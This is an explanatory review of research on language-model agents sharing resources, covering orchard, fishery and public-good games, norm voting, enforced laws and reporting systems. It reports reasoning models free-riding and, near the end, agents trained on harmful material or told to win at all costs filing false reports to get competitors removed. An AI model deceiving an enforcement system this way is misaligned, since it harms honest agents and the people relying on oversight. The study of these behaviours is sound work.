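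Claude Opus 5.5 agents used similar observations to divide the work. One agent noted which teammates were lightening the dark waste and which were clearing the light waste, and decided to clear what they left behind. It also planned to harvest late in the trial. Claude's teams kept more agents involved in cleaning than any other model's, although the number fell in Claude's teams too.

### Every orchard ran out

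No team kept its orchard alive for a full OpenHarvest trial. Seven of the eight models stripped their orchards early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5's agents made the apples last much longer and had an average return of 13.5 points, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models.

By the last trial, Claude's agents had discovered 76% of the payoffs, about the same as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (76%) and GPT-6-Sol (78%). But they were better at waiting for apples to reach their most valuable stage. Claude's agents ate 72% of their apples at that stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models.

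After a patch died in the first trial, one Claude agent wrote itself the rule "Never take the last 3 of a patch." Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that holding back did not help them, because the others would take the apples anyway. The others were copies of the same model, and some had reached the same conclusion. But no agent could propose a limit or promise to keep to one, so the rule stayed private and never became a norm.

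### One cooperator in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after detecting that one teammate never did. It earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

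In OpenHarvest, a team that mixed Claude with other models stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker single-model teams did, and Claude's return fell to the level of the others. One Claude agent wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Claude still tried to pick apples at their best stage but no longer left any to regrow.

In OpenCleanup, an agent that cleans makes more apples grow whatever the others do, and may get to eat some of them. In the game's Schelling diagram, a lone cooperator does better than the members of a group in which everyone defects. In OpenHarvest, an agent that spares an apple usually leaves it for somebody else, so it would have to stop the others to protect the orchard. One Claude agent fired at the teammate that was stripping the most patches but had no way to tell it why, and noted that one or two hits had not stopped the teammate.

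These results come from only three seeds per world, each with one map and one set of hidden rules, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The failure of every team to preserve its orchard is more convincing, as is Claude's large lead when playing with copies of itself. The ban on communication may have made cooperation harder.

### Fishing with conversation

The earlier *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months and can talk to each other. In the lake version, the agents privately choose how much fish to catch each month, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

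If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes just one ton more, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month.

Most models of the time failed to keep their groups' shared resource going for all 12 months. GPT-4o groups succeeded in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in 47%, GPT-4-turbo groups in 40%, Qwen-110B groups in 20% and GPT-4 groups in 7%. The other models' groups never succeeded, and many used up the resource in the first month. These models are now far out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

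The experiments on what helped are more useful today. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the more successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. About 54% of what they said was negotiation, 45% was sharing information, and 1% was excuses and punishments. The agreed limit was not binding, but the agents could see each month who had exceeded it. In OpenHarvest, by contrast, an agent can see what others eat only within its own view.

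Piatti and colleagues also tried a form of moral reasoning called universalization, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink. Groups then survived four months longer on average.

The added sentence asked the agents to imagine everyone doing the same, but it also gave them the sustainable amount, so it may have helped them mainly with arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues tested models individually, even the best chose a sustainable catch no more than 30% of the time, and scores on this test were closely related to how long groups survived. One could separate these two effects by giving some groups only the sustainable amount.

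### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models that reason at length were worse at cooperating in a public-good game based on an experiment with people. This suggests that poor arithmetic is not the main obstacle to cooperation. In the game, seven agents play 15 rounds without talking. In each round they choose between a group with sanctions and one without, receive 20 tokens, and decide how many to contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members.

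Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent rewarding another member gives them one token, and each token spent punishing a member takes three away from them.

If all seven agents join this group, contribute everything and use no sanctions, each ends the round with 52 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends with about 67, because each token it contributes would return only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to it. If each of the other six then spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens, more than the roughly 15 it gained by free-riding.

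The table shows some of the results. A free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
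| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models. The two o1 models often free-rode, whereas o3-mini at medium reasoning steadily contributed about half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning, where 30% were free-riders, each come from a single run. The results are therefore better evidence about certain early reasoning models than about reasoning in general.

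The models' explanations suggest why they behaved differently. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. A Llama agent justified contributing all its tokens by saying that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. But an agent gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes, so contributing lowers its own earnings, before any rewards from other agents. Llama may have cooperated partly because of this mistake.

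Unlike people, the models also used rewards more often than punishments. They may have understood deterrence and still preferred rewards, since a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment removes four tokens from the two agents combined. There is little reason to accept that loss if everyone is already contributing.

### Fishing effort, punishment and imitation

The agents in GovSim and the public-good game knew how their actions affected their payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from agents and let them influence one another through punishment, imitation and voting. They presented the model at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems.

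Ten villagers share a lake. In each round, villager *i* chooses an effort eᵢ between 0 and 1, and its catch depends on this effort, on fishing efficiency α and on the stock of fish R:

hᵢ = α × eᵢ × R

If R⁺ fish remain after everyone has fished, the stock in the next round is:

R⁺ + r × R⁺ × (1 − R⁺/K)

Here *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the most fish the lake can hold, which is 300. The fish population grows fastest when the lake is half full, at 150 fish. At that point, a rich lake (*r* = 0.6) gains 0.6 × 150 × 0.5 = 45 fish per round, or 4.5 per villager, while a harsh lake (*r* = 0.2) gains 15, or 1.5 per villager.

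A villager's wealth rises by the amount it catches and falls by the fixed amount it eats. A villager can also spend wealth to punish another, and it loses wealth when others punish it. A villager whose wealth drops below zero starves. The run counts as a collapse when the first villager starves or the fish run out, so a group can fail by catching too little as well as too much.

The researchers first tested the model with simple rule-following agents. These punish others for exceeding the shared limit, and sometimes copy the strategy of a randomly chosen villager. The probability that *i* copies *k* depends on the difference in their average payoffs P:

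1 / (1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

With δ = 1, a villager has an 88% chance of copying someone whose payoff is 2 higher and a 12% chance of copying someone whose payoff is 2 lower. The shared limit is the median of the villagers' proposed limits.

When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the stock declined faster. This supports the idea that punishment sustained cooperation. It does not show that agents would punish at a cost to themselves, because the published settings put that cost at zero, although the model allows it to be higher.

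### Voting on a limit

Language-model agents play villagers who share a resource and make their decisions in words. Each agent starts with a personal principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". The agents see one another's effort and total payoff, choose whether to punish anyone, propose community policies and vote on them. The winning policy is added to every agent's instructions. Agents can imitate one another only by taking others' success into account, since no formula determines whom they copy.

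Gupta and colleagues ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition. In the harsh lake, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer when they started with altruistic principles. Groups of smaller models collapsed early with either kind of principle. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they fished too little.

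Examples of the policies suggest that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded partly because it lowered its recommended effort sooner than GPT-4o. Both models began by recommending the maximum effort of 1.0. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1 had settled on 0.6, with exceptions for villagers who were running out of wealth. GPT-4o moved to "0.9 or lower", then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only by round 30. A rule that sets only an upper limit also doesn't stop villagers from starving.

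The researchers removed imitation, voting or both from groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to find out which mattered more. The table gives average survival across the three models, both lakes and all starting principles. The figure for groups that kept both imitation and voting is derived from the overall average of 21.0.

| What agents could use | Rounds survived |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 16.2 |
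| Others' success only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | 23.0 |

Voting accounted for most of the increase in how long groups lasted, and seeing who was successful seems to have made voting less effective. In a shared fishery, the richest villager may be the one that has overfished most, so copying it can speed up the collapse. Groups with selfish principles lasted 38.2 rounds on average when they could vote but not imitate. The benefit of voting varied by model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

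Groups could collapse even when their agents held similar norms. GPT-4o-mini was one of the smaller models whose groups collapsed early in the harsh lake, although its agents ended up with some of the most similar personal norms of any model.

### Laws that take effect automatically

Villagers can still ignore a written policy after voting on it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) limits that freedom in a new version of the GovSim fishery. Agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The game then runs each law that passes in every round. A law can limit catches, fine agents, redistribute fish or expel a member.

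Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round. When the lake could supply 50 units, 52.5% of groups without laws and 75% of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. When the supply fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents proposed laws to expel some of their number, which would have left fewer to feed, but rarely passed them. Across all conditions, they approved 35% of proposed catch limits and under 2% of proposals whose preview named an agent to expel. Many expulsion laws were also too drastic. Of the 118 in the scarce lake that named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two at once.

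How a law appeared on the ballot strongly affected whether agents approved it. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the ballot preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Most agents in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it.

Extended reasoning raised group survival in the scarce lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups removed members. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival by the same amount, and ten of its 11 successful groups kept all five agents by sharing out the reserve. Reasoning helped in the lake because agents could use it to design and pass binding rules. The o1 models that free-rode in the public-good game could use it only to choose their own contributions and sanctions.

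### From a stated rule to an observed norm

A catch limit in Rehm's fishery changes behaviour because the game enforces it, even if no agent thinks exceeding it is wrong. The agreements in GovSim come closer to social norms, because agents set a limit in conversation, noticed when someone exceeded it and expressed concern.

Piatti and colleagues tested how robust these agreements were by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. They told it to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. In one run, it took a large amount at first, then reduced its catch after the others discussed the limit with it, even though it had not helped set that limit. But adding a greedy newcomer lowered the survival rate from 53% to 33%, so persuasion often wasn't enough.

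Sanctions don't always change behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that agents in a simulated town behaved the same after being sanctioned. This result may not generalise, because all the agents used Grok models and a single agent committed most of the crimes.

Agents can also misuse enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave agents written norms and let them report violations in three simulated settings: social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a fishery. Agents that the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material broke the norms more often than the others. When any report was enough to remove its target, they also made false reports about competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings, and well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. A report in such a system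 is therefore poor evidence of a norm.

Ye and Steinhardt then tested more robust designs that check reports, consider each reporter's past accuracy and penalise repeated false reports more heavily. No design was best in every case, but one that combined these features ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misbehaving agent.

In the fishery, the agents trained on harmful material mostly reported real violations. A marketing agent can benefit from removing any competitor, but a fishing agent has a particular reason to report overfishers, because they deplete the stock it depends on. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too.
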